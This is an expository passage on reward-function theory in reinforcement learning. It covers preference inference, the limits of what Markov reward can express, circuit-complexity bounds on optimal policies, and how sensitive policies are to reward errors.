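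### Separating a person's reward from their planning

The reward R_π is also used in the proof that the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann write each explanation as a pair (p, R) of a possibly flawed planner p and a reward function R that together produce the person's policy π. Any reward function is compatible with π, because some planner maps it to π.

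Three degenerate pairs are about as short as any compatible pair can be:

- an indifferent planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a greedy planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward R_π;
- an anti-greedy planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward −R_π.

A program can build each of these degenerate pairs from π with a few extra instructions, and it can compute π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest compatible pair. A contrived programming language could make this constant huge, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages in which steps such as negation and picking the best action are short.

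The same reasoning applies to a reward that reverses a person's wishes. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), and the lengths of their descriptions differ by at most a constant.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair implies how far the person falls short of their own aims in every situation. For example, people who have just seen an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, will pay more for goods if the number is high. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this effect for each kind of product and each person. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since the indifferent and greedy planners imply that the person never makes a mistake. People also disagree about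 which choices are irrational, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine this.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a sensible pair can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for someone's behaviour computes their wishes and applies their flawed planning. The degenerate pairs are built from π, so their shortest descriptions would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. He also argued that the case against simplicity would apply to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate explanation could start with an empty universe and add a law that lists everything that happens next.

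Armstrong answered that the comparison fails because predicting events corresponds to predicting the person's policy, which simplicity can help with, while splitting the policy into wishes and planning is a further step. He also argued that a sensible pair yields both the policy and the facts about the person's biases, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both. Unless there is a simple way to compute the biases from the policy, that program is longer than the shortest program for the policy alone. Nobody has found such a way, despite trying for a long time. Kokotajlo thought this argument assumed its conclusion.

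The conjecture seems open. People's failure to find a simple method is weak evidence about description length, because a method with a short description could still require searching through astronomically many programs. But Kokotajlo's reply doesn't refute the theorem. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair are longer by at most a constant, and which pair is shortest could depend on the programming language. Kokotajlo also suspected that simplicity isn't enough, though for other reasons. Both sides accept that the inference may require something beyond the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and they think people share many of them, since people often agree about what others want.

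### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

So far, the task has been to produce one policy that acts on the current state. For any such task, R_π is a reward that expresses it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is much broader. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis for Markov reward functions, which depend only on the latest step. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express.

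One of their examples needs only two states and two actions, A and B. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so the acceptable policies are AB (A in the first state, B in the second) and BA. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then A and B are both optimal in each state. AA and BB are therefore optimal too, even though the task rules them out.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that, in general, a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if one can define it by listing the allowed actions in each state and accepting every combination. The 16 optimal policies in the small maze form such a set. With two states and two actions, there are 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies, and 9 of them meet this condition. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, 15¹⁰⁰⁰ sets meet it, or about 2³⁹⁰⁷. There are roughly 2 to the power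 of 2²⁰⁰⁰ sets in total, so for almost all of them, no reward of any length makes exactly those policies optimal.

Most random sets of policies are as useless as random policies, but some of the excluded tasks are easy to state. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it, but a reward that makes all four optimal also makes every mixture of directions optimal. Another is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if each of the three moves is optimal, and then always playing rock is also optimal.

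Abel and colleagues also tried a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A designer can then accept AA, AB and BA but not BB by giving B a slightly smaller reward than A in both states. The looser standard doesn't help when only AB and BA are acceptable and actions don't affect which state comes next. The returns of AB and BA then add up to the same total as those of AA and BB, so AB and BA can't both have higher returns than the other two.

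To find out how common the problem is, they drew random sets of policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets under either standard. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact percentages from such small environments probably don't carry over to practical tasks, but the failures aren't confined to contrived examples.

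Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it by one action. The algorithm works only if rewards can be any number. If a designer allows only a fixed, finite set of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so restricting the values can make a reward much harder to find. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

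Using several reward signals removes one of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some collection of Markov rewards. The designer must then write several reward functions, and a planner that maximizes a single number no longer suffices.

### The conditions under which a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five conditions:

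- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
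- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are the standard ones from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for representing preferences by a single number, the utility. They are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history, since the reward for each step can be the change in utility at that step. With the fifth condition, the reward no longer needs to depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step, and the factor in the fifth condition becomes the discount for that step. They have also published a formal version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

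Suppose a visitor to a museum wants to see as many different rooms as possible. In the entrance hall, the visitor would rather see either the map room or the garden than stay put. If every plan instead starts with a visit to the map room, seeing that room again is worth nothing, so the visitor no longer prefers it to staying put but still prefers the garden as strongly as before. No single factor fits both cases, so the goal violates the fifth condition, and no Markov reward expresses it if the visitor observes only the current room.

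The fifth condition also greatly reduces how many numbers must be stored. If there are ten possible combinations of observation and action, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps. A table of utilities needs an entry for each history, but a Markov reward needs only ten rewards and ten discount factors. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) makes the same point about a related condition, that the past never changes how someone ranks possible futures. Under that condition, two numbers for each possible transition replace one number for each possible history. The full table of utilities takes more storage, but a short program may still generate it, as it would for the museum visitor.

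The theorem doesn't show that real goals satisfy its five conditions. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all of them, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Completeness rules out a goal with parts that can't be compared, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Having no view about how to trade one against the other is different from being indifferent between them, but a reward function has to give each a number.

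### Adding memory with reward machines

Some of the missing tasks become expressible if the reward can depend on a summary of the past. A reward machine does this with a finite set of memory states, rules for transitions between them as events happen, and a reward for each transition. Five memory states are enough for "always move in the same direction", one for "no move yet" and one for each of the four directions. The machine stores the direction of the first move and gives a reward of −1 for any later move in a different direction.

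Treating the memory as part of the state makes the reward Markov again, so an ordinary planner can use it. Both inequalities then hold for the enlarged environment, with the text of the machine's rules added to the length of the reward. The agent also needs access to the memory, and a policy table needs an entry for each pair of square and memory state, so it can be five times as long.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a range of such languages for writing goals. They list temporal logic, which people often implement with reward machines, as more expressive than Markov reward. Temporal logic can express the kinds of patterns in time that programmers write as regular expressions. They also list reward programs, which are arbitrary programs that compute rewards and can express still more. They note that researchers studying what rewards can express have so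 far paid little attention to description length.

For the museum visitor, the reward program must record which rooms the visitor has seen and return 1 whenever a new one appears. This takes only a few more lines than a reward for reaching one particular room. With 20 rooms, however, the record can take 2²⁰ values, so the enlarged environment has up to about a million memory states for each room the visitor might be in.

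## Proofs about running size: simple rewards whose optimal policies need large circuits

The bounds on description length don't limit how long a policy's program runs, so a policy with a short description can still be far too slow to use. To act in time, the agent needs a policy with a manageable running size. A modest circuit can replace the full policy table for some tasks, but probably not for others.

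### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit passes bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and an output. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so a problem whose inputs can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The family has polynomial size if the size of its circuits never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n³.

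The proofs use six classes of yes-or-no problems:

- AC0: circuits of polynomial size solve the problem at a fixed depth, whatever the input length, with any number of inputs per gate.
- TC0: the same, with extra gates that output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- P: a program solves the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time if someone supplies the right evidence, such as the solution to a puzzle.
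- PSPACE: a program solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- P/poly: circuits of polynomial size solve the problem, at any depth and however hard it is to find them.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so small circuits for any NP-complete problem would give small circuits for all of NP. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0. They believe, but haven't proved, that P is larger than TC0, that NP is larger than P, and that P/poly contains neither all of NP nor all of PSPACE.

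Some policies with short descriptions have a huge running size. Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by counting circuits, that nearly all tables with 2ᵐ yes-or-no entries need roughly 2ᵐ/m gates. A short program can go through the tables in order, compare each one with every circuit below that size, and print the first table that none of them computes. For m = 100, the program is only a few lines long, but the table it prints is a policy that needs about 10²⁸ gates. The reward function that gives 1 for following this policy therefore also has a short description.

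That reward is as slow to compute as the policy, so no designer could use it. Rewards for checkmate or for reaching a maze exit are fast to compute as well as short. It is harder to find a reward and an environment that small circuits can compute but whose optimal policy needs a large circuit.

### An environment built from a verifier

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) constructs such environments from Arthur–Merlin games, a standard tool in complexity theory. Arthur, the verifier, is a fast program. Merlin, the prover, has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true. Arthur sends coin flips as challenges, Merlin replies, and after a polynomial number of steps Arthur accepts or rejects. Merlin has a strategy that always makes Arthur accept if the statement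 is true, but if it is false, Arthur almost certainly rejects, whatever Merlin replies.

For example, the statement might be that the points of a certain network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Arthur flips coins to pick a random link, and Merlin has to give the colours of its two ends. Earlier work had proved that every problem in PSPACE, including some that probably lie far outside NP, has a game of this kind.

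Allender and colleagues turn the game into a Markov decision process as follows:

1. The state is a complete snapshot of Arthur's program, including its memory and the statement under test. It takes polynomially many bits.
2. There are two actions, 0 and 1. When it is Merlin's turn to send a bit, the agent's action is that bit. When Arthur flips a coin or does a calculation, both actions have the same effect.
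3. Each step advances the game by one step. Every bit of the next snapshot depends on only a few bits of the present one, so the description of the environment is small.
4. One bit of the state records whether Arthur has accepted. The reward is 1 if that bit is on and 0 otherwise.

The agent now plays Merlin, so its policy is Merlin's strategy. The best expected return from a starting state is the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin replies as well as possible. This probability is 1 for a true statement and almost 0 for a false one.

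Suppose a small circuit computed a policy that always earned at least 1% of the best return. We could then build a slightly larger circuit that tests statements. It would simulate the game 1,000 times, using the policy circuit for Merlin's replies, and answer "true" if Arthur accepted at least once. If the statement is true, Arthur has at least a 1% chance of accepting in each run, so the chance that he rejects in all 1,000 is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the statement is false, he will almost certainly reject in every run. A standard result lets us replace the coin flips with a fixed list that works for every statement of the given length.

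Small policy circuits would give small circuits for every problem in PSPACE. So if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, there is a family of these environments where, for infinitely many sizes n, no polynomial-size circuit earns even a polynomially small fraction of the optimum from every starting state. Under a stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues extend this to exponentially small fractions.

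The result is about which policies exist, so it holds for any method of finding them. Earlier work had shown that it is hard to compute a policy from a description of the environment, but a compact policy might still have existed. A valid colouring of a network, for example, may be very hard to find, yet two bits per point are enough to store it. In the environments of Allender and colleagues, no small policy does well. This rules out neural networks of polynomial size too, since circuits of polynomial size can compute anything such networks can.

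The assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. A program can find Merlin's best reply by exploring the possible continuations one at a time, using only polynomial memory. If PSPACE were contained in P/poly, small circuits could therefore compute the optimal policy.

### The parity problem with four bits

A policy and its value function can differ in complexity. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example in which the state is a string of n bits. At each step, the agent names two positions and the environment flips the bits there. If the agent names the same position twice, nothing changes. The reward is 1 for every step that starts with all bits at 0, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts n steps.

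Four bits give 16 states. From 0110, the agent can flip the second and third bits to reach 0000 in one step, then collect a reward of 1 in each of the three remaining steps. From 1111, it needs two steps to reach 0000. It can never reach 0000 from 0111, because each action changes the number of 1s by two or leaves it the same.

| Number of 1s | Number of states | Best return in four steps |
|---|---|---|
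| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | 0 |

The reward function needs one AND gate applied to the negated bits, and the dynamics also have a small circuit of fixed depth, but the value function does not. The best return is above 0 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a circuit for the values would also compute parity, which is outside AC0.

Suppose a two-layer circuit, an OR of several ANDs, has to output 1 when the number of 1s in its input is even and 0 otherwise. Each AND must take every bit as input, since flipping a bit it left out would change the right answer but not the AND's output. Each AND therefore outputs 1 for only one string, so the circuit needs a separate AND for every string with an even number of 1s. Four bits need 8 ANDs, and 100 bits need 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Extra layers reduce the number of gates, but for any fixed depth it still grows exponentially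 in some power of the number of bits.

However, the agent can act optimally by always flipping the first 1 and the last 1. Checking whether a bit is the first 1 takes a single AND gate, since the bit must be on and every bit before it must be off, so the policy has a small circuit of fixed depth. If the number of 1s is odd, the return is 0 whatever the agent does, so every action is optimal and the agent doesn't need to check whether the number is odd or even.

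Even the values are hard to compute only for shallow circuits. If the depth can grow with the input, a circuit can compute parity by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. For 100 bits, this takes seven rounds and 99 combinations, each using a few gates. The value function therefore has a small running size, because running size doesn't limit depth.

Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of gap for a broader class of environments in which a counter steps through the positions of a string and the agent decides whether to flip the current bit. The agent gets a reward when the whole string matches a target. An optimal policy compares the current bit with the target and flips it if they differ. The value depends on how many bits differ, and AC0 circuits can't compute that number either.

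### Problems with a hard policy and problems with only a hard value

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the gap found by Zhu and colleagues is small, because the values in those broader environments lie in TC0. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can compute them. Feng and Zhong find two kinds of environments with larger gaps.

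They base one on 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", such as "x or y or not z". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. With three variables, eight different clauses use all three, one for each pattern of "not". Each of the eight possible assignments breaks exactly one of these clauses, so any seven can be satisfied together, but all eight can't.

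In the 3-SAT environment, the state contains a formula with n clauses and an assignment that starts at all zeros. The agent first chooses whether to give up, which guarantees a reward of 0.5 at the end. If it continues, it sets the variables one at a time and gets 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the formula consists of all eight possible clauses on three variables, no assignment satisfies it and the agent should give up, but if any one of those clauses is missing, the agent should continue. A shallow circuit can check an assignment, but choosing the first action optimally requires deciding whether the formula has a solution. The optimal policy and the optimal values are both NP-complete, so if P/poly doesn't contain NP, no circuit of polynomial size computes either.

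The difficulty comes from requiring a single policy to handle every formula. For any single formula, n + 1 bits are enough to specify whether to continue and how to set each variable. Unlike the policies of Allender and colleagues, the 3-SAT policy is also easy to approximate, because an agent that always gives up earns at least half of the optimum on every formula.

Feng and Zhong's other main example uses the circuit-value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit. The state contains a circuit and the gate values computed so far. The agent picks a gate, and the environment fills in its value if the values it depends on are known. The reward is 1 whenever the output gate has the value 1. Suppose gates 1 and 2 have the fixed values 1 and 0, gate 3 is the OR of the two, and gate 4, the output, is the NOT of gate 3. The agent should evaluate the gates in order, which gives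 an output of 0. If gate 3 were an AND, the output would be 1, but the agent should still evaluate the gates in the same order.

The policy is in AC0, because the agent only has to find a gate that is ready. The value depends on the output, and predicting it is P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. If TC0 is smaller than P, a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't represent the values. But a deeper circuit of polynomial size can represent them by evaluating the gates.

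| Environment | Reward and dynamics | Optimal policy | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | AC0 | AC0 | outside AC0, small with more depth |
| Circuit value | AC0 | AC0 | P-complete |
| 3-SAT | AC0 | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Arthur–Merlin game | each bit depends on a few others | no small circuit unless P/poly contains PSPACE | no small circuit unless P/poly contains PSPACE |

Feng and Zhong propose a hierarchy in which the environment and reward are easiest to represent, the policy is harder, and the value function is hardest. If the number of actions is polynomial, the optimal policy can't be much harder to represent than the optimal action values, because a circuit that computes those values needs only a modest number of extra gates to compare them and pick the largest. But the environment can be the hardest part to represent, for example when its dynamics are complicated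 and the reward is always 0, which makes every policy optimal.

The hierarchy matters for critics, the models that estimate values during training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), which proposes generative critics for language model training, restates Feng and Zhong's result and concludes that computing a value may take more sequential reasoning than a shallow network can do in one pass.

### Measurements on simulated robots

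Both groups also tested whether values are harder to approximate than rewards in ordinary benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to control five simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including a four-legged "ant" and a hopping leg, and recorded their movements. They then trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to use the state and action to predict the next state, the reward, and the agent's estimate of the return. In all five environments, the networks made much larger relative errors on the return than on the next state or the reward. The result was the same for other network sizes and for two other ways of estimating the return.

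Feng and Zhong repeated the experiment on four environments and also measured the error for the policy. They used networks of several sizes and between 30,000 and 300,000 recorded steps. In every setting, the error was largest for the values, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the reward and dynamics.

These measurements agree with the hierarchy, but they don't measure running size. Fitting error depends on the training method as well as the function. The policies and values also came from trained agents, which may be far from optimal, so some of their complexity may be an accident of training. The rewards were easy to fit, as expected, because people wrote them as short formulas.

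### Small policies for gridworlds and other structured tasks

Many environments have small optimal policies. If the environment is deterministic and the agent always starts in the same state, a list of actions is enough, and its length is at most the number of steps. An optimal policy has to be large only if the agent can face many different situations, such as different formulas or different coin flips.

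*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) proves that a long list of actions can be replaced by a short program. Its gridworlds are square areas divided into polygonal regions. In each region the agent can move only in certain directions, and it has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible. In one example, five regions force the agent to spiral around the target. A program with four rules, one for each diagonal line the agent crosses, gets it to the target. Each rule specifies the next diagonal and which end of it to aim for, and the program repeats the rules until the agent reaches the target's edge.

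Shabadi and colleagues give an example where a simpler kind of program, with one fixed action per region, fails. The shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first going right and then left. Their language therefore has loops that apply one set of rules until the agent reaches a given edge, and then the program moves to the next set. They took the idea from a mechanical mouse that Shannon built in 1950, which used relay switches to store where to turn in a maze.

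For a gridworld of this kind with R regions, Shabadi and colleagues prove that some optimal program has a size of at most a constant times R⁴, regardless of the number of moves. But this bound counts each coordinate as one unit, however many digits it has. In their more careful analysis, the space needed to store a line segment can grow with the length of the path, so a program with few rules may still contain very long numbers. They leave open whether much smaller programs could come close to the optimal number of moves.

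Other kinds of structure keep policies small too. A shopkeeper who reorders whenever stock falls below a certain level needs to remember only that level, although predicting profits from each stock level is more complicated. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which the number of actions limits the complexity of the optimal policy, while the value function can become more and more complex as the state space grows.

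### From worst-case theorems to ordinary tasks

If their assumptions hold, the hardness theorems refute the claim that a simple reward in a simple environment always has a small optimal policy. They give much less information about any particular task, because they describe how circuit size grows across a family of ever larger environments. Chess has a single board of 64 squares, so the theorems cannot show whether a small circuit could play it perfectly.

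The theorems also concern the worst case, because an optimal policy for the 3-SAT environment has to be right about every formula, including the hardest. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), that current tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems such as route planning. Allender and colleagues go somewhat beyond the worst case by showing that the underlying problem can be chosen so that every small policy does very badly on a non-negligible fraction of states. But these states belong to a specially constructed environment, and nobody has shown that driving or managing a warehouse resembles it.

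The assumptions remain unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture that concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. This doesn't imply the corresponding statement about circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which might be much more powerful (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). In December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he still believed P ≠ NP but didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He added that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

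Widely held assumptions about hardness can also be false. Until October 2026, many theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm that runs in subexponential time. The 3-SAT policy therefore has circuits of subexponential size, although they may still need to be larger than any polynomial.

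For real formulas, this may make no difference. OpenAI independently found a similar algorithm, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A proof that small policies exist for large enough n can be as uninformative about practical sizes as a proof that they don't.

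### Exchanging description length for running time

The environments built from Arthur–Merlin games can have a fast reward and an optimal policy with a short description but a large running size. Arthur's program is the same for every size n, so a short program can take n, write out the environment and run an exhaustive planner on it. The resulting policy's description is therefore at most a constant longer than that of n. But if PSPACE isn't contained in P/poly, the policy's running size grows faster than every polynomial. The description can be short even though the running size is large because a program can repeat the same few instructions trillions of times, while a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition.

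In the 3-SAT environment, suppose a formula has ten clauses and up to ten variables. Each of its 30 terms is one of 20 possibilities, so a table with one entry per formula would need about 10³⁹ (20³⁰) entries. A program of a few lines can try all 1,024 assignments, which takes about 10,000 clause checks. A circuit that does all these checks at once needs well under a million gates. With 100 variables, the program is hardly any longer, but there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody could build a circuit that checks them all at once.

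Adding code to a program can make it faster. Modern 3-SAT solvers use thousands of lines of code to spot dead ends early, and they are far faster than exhaustive search on many practical formulas. Trained game networks take this much further by storing the results of a long computation so that each move is quick.

*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the effect of time from the effect of description length by comparing classes of policies with different time limits while capping every policy's description length at a constant. It proves that for some tasks, the class with the higher time limit contains an optimal policy, while every policy in the class with the lower limit does arbitrarily worse.

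## Proofs about sensitivity: how the optimal policy changes when the reward does

Campolo compared training with decompression and warned that, because errors propagate, any mistake in the short description of a goal could produce arbitrarily large errors in the full policy. Whether he is right depends on how we measure the errors. We can measure a mistake in a reward function by how much it changes the text or the rewards, and a mistake in a policy by how many states the agent acts differently in or how much return it loses.

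### A bound on the lost return

Suppose the designer wants the reward function R but writes R̂, and the two never differ by more than ε for any state and action. A fixed policy then earns almost the same return under both, since the differences add up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

The best achievable return can't change by more than this either. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical study of why reinforcement learning can make language models brittle, states this standard result for the optimal value of each action.

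The designer will get π̂, the policy that is optimal for R̂, and wants to know how it does under R compared with π*, the policy that is optimal for R. Replacing R with R̂ lowers the return of π* by at most ε/(1−γ). Under R̂, π̂ does at least as well as π*. Going back to R lowers the return of π̂ by at most another ε/(1−γ). Measured by R, the loss from optimising the wrong reward is therefore at most

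2ε/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1−0.99) = 100, so planning with R̂ loses at most 2 points out of 100. The loss can reach 2, for example when an agent chooses once between an option that gives a reward of 0.51 per step forever and one that gives 0.49, for returns of 51 and 49. If R̂ assigns 0.50 to both, a planner using R̂ may choose the second and lose exactly 2.

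The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so a small error in every reward can't cause an error in return that grows without limit as the environment gets bigger. Campolo's warning is therefore too strong if we measure errors by rewards and returns.

The bound is of little use when rewards are sparse, though. The best return in any of the mazes is 1, so a guarantee of losing at most 2 rules nothing out. In a corridor of 100 squares with γ = 0.9, the exit is worth 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, from the far end. If a bug gives the agent a reward of 0.000004 each time it walks into the wall at that end, doing this forever returns 0.00004, so the agent never leaves. It loses all of the 0.00003 it could have got by reaching the exit, and this loss is well within the bound.

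### Ties between actions

The policy can change abruptly even when the return doesn't. On four squares of the three-by-three maze, moving up and moving right are equally good. If the reward function subtracts 0.001 for each move to the right, the agent goes up first on all four squares, because discounting makes a later penalty smaller. If the penalty is for moving up, the agent goes right first on all four. In the open maze a thousand squares wide, the same switch changes the best move on 998,001 of the million squares, as long as the penalty is small enough that the long walk is still worthwhile. Campolo was right about the table of moves, but the agent loses nothing in terms of the original reward, because all the routes are equally short.

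Xu proves that something similar can happen wherever there is a tie. Take a state where two actions have the same value, and raise the value of one of them by a small amount δ. The Bellman equation, read backwards, gives a reward function that produces exactly these new values:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The new reward function differs from the old one by at most (1+γ)δ, yet the favoured action is now the only optimal one. Since δ can be as small as we like, an arbitrarily small change in the reward function can flip the choice. Choosing uniformly at random among m tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because the favoured action's probability still goes from 1/m to 1.

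In a finite environment with no ties for the best action, a small enough change in the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If each reward changes by at most ε, each action's value changes by at most ε/(1−γ), so the best action stays best if its value exceeds the second-best action's by more than 2ε/(1−γ). In the corridor of four squares, the smallest gap is on square 1, where moving right is worth 0.729 and wasting a step is worth 0.656. Errors below 0.0036 in the rewards therefore can't change the optimal policy. This bound is conservative, since the smallest error that could change the policy is about 0.054.

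According to Xu, ties are normal for language models, because many different texts can answer a question correctly and a reward for correctness alone gives them all the same score. A small extra term can break these ties, and designers sometimes add one for this purpose. One method Xu discusses gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) by which the model's reasoning misses a requested length. This penalty can add up, since missing the length by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3. Models trained this way learned to keep to the requested length, and they solved more problems than a model whose reasoning was simply cut off at the same length.

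### Smoothing the policy with an entropy bonus

The designer can remove the jumps by rewarding the agent for acting unpredictably. Entropy measures how random a choice is, from 0 when one action is certain to its highest value when all actions are equally likely. If the designer adds α times the entropy of each choice to the reward, exactly one policy is optimal, and it gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q now includes future entropy bonuses.

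Suppose an agent makes a single choice between A and B, after which the run ends. B pays 1. A pays 1.01, but an adjustment to the reward function lowers this to 0.99. Without the bonus, the optimal policy switches from always choosing A to always choosing B. With α = 0.1, the probability of A falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

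ε/(2α(1−γ))

The example has no future steps, so γ is effectively 0 and the formula allows a shift of up to 10 percentage points, while the actual shift is 5.

The drawback is a lower return. If A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.9, an agent with α = 0.1 still chooses B 27% of the time and earns 0.973 on average instead of 1. Reducing α to 0.01 removes nearly all of this loss, but then the adjustment from 1.01 to 0.99 moves the probability of A from 73% to 27%.

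The policy no longer jumps when the reward changes, but over long horizons it can still change very steeply. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula limits the shift to 5, which rules nothing out because a policy can't shift more than its total probability of 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would require α = 5. With two actions, the agent could then earn a bonus of about 3.5 per step for choosing at random, more than three times the largest task reward.

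For language models, designers more commonly penalise the policy for drifting from the base model. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same actions. Xu describes this penalty as a tie-breaker too, because among policies with equal rewards it favours the one closest to the base model. When ties are common, the base model can therefore determine much of the policy that the reward doesn't. Xu's experiments used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, in a single choice between two actions, a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply the base model's odds of choosing the better action by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the penalty decides only between actions whose rewards are almost identical.

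### Xu's perturbation experiments

Xu looked for this kind of sensitivity in a model with 72 billion parameters that handles both text and images. Training used three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general tasks), each with its own reward model, a network that grades answers. Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same prompts in the same proportions, and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

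Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Xu doesn't measure how far the modified reward model's scores moved, so nobody can compare the shift with ε. Removing prompts changes the data and leaves the reward functions as they were. There was one model for each condition, and Xu notes elsewhere that random noise in training makes separate runs diverge, which could account for some of the differences. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and these models were surely not optimal. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks a systematic quantitative test.

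### Small edits and missing terms

The bounds measure a mistake by how much it changes the reward values, but a designer edits the text of the reward function, and a tiny edit can change those values as much as possible. Byrnes gives the example of a program like AlphaZero that gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing. If someone swaps the signs, the same training produces an agent that gets better and better at losing, until it is superhuman at a different game, "Anti-Reversi".

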